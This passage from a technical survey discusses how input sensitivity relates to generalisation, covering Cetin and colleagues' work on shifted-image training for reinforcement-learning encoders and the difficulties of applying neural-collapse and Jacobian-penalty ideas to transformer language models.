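Cetin and colleagues consider low sensitivity a by-product of stable features rather than the cause of success. They tested this by limiting how far the encoder's last convolutional layer could stretch its input. The limit sometimes improved agents trained without shifted images, but they still did worse than agents trained with shifted images. This supports their view, although the limit applied to only one layer and did not control the sensitivity of the whole encoder. They attribute the failure of training without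 shifts to gradients that vary abruptly between neighbouring positions in the feature maps, and a method that smooths these gradients worked without shifted images.

### Transformers and language models

The argument from neural collapse does not carry over directly to language models, as Munn and colleagues acknowledge. A language model predicts the next token, so every token in its vocabulary is a class. With p features, at most p + 1 class means can all be equally far apart, so a model with 4096 features and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens cannot arrange its classes this way. The classes are also unbalanced, because some tokens are far more common than others.

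The Jacobian is also much larger. For a text of 1000 tokens with 4096 components each, the Jacobian from the first layer's input to the last layer's output has about 17 trillion entries, which take up 67 terabytes as 32-bit numbers. *Chaos in reason* (2026) therefore computes Jacobians for one part of a transformer block at a time. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) adapts a penalty on Jacobians and Hessians to language models by summing their Frobenius norms over all blocks and tokens.

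A sum over blocks can differ greatly from the sensitivity of the whole model, because one block may shrink what another has amplified. Random probes can estimate the norm of the full Jacobian without storing it, so memory need not rule out a survey like Novak and colleagues' on language models. A harder problem is that text changes by whole tokens. The vectors for two different tokens are a finite distance apart, so the derivative at one need not predict how the output changes when the other replaces it.
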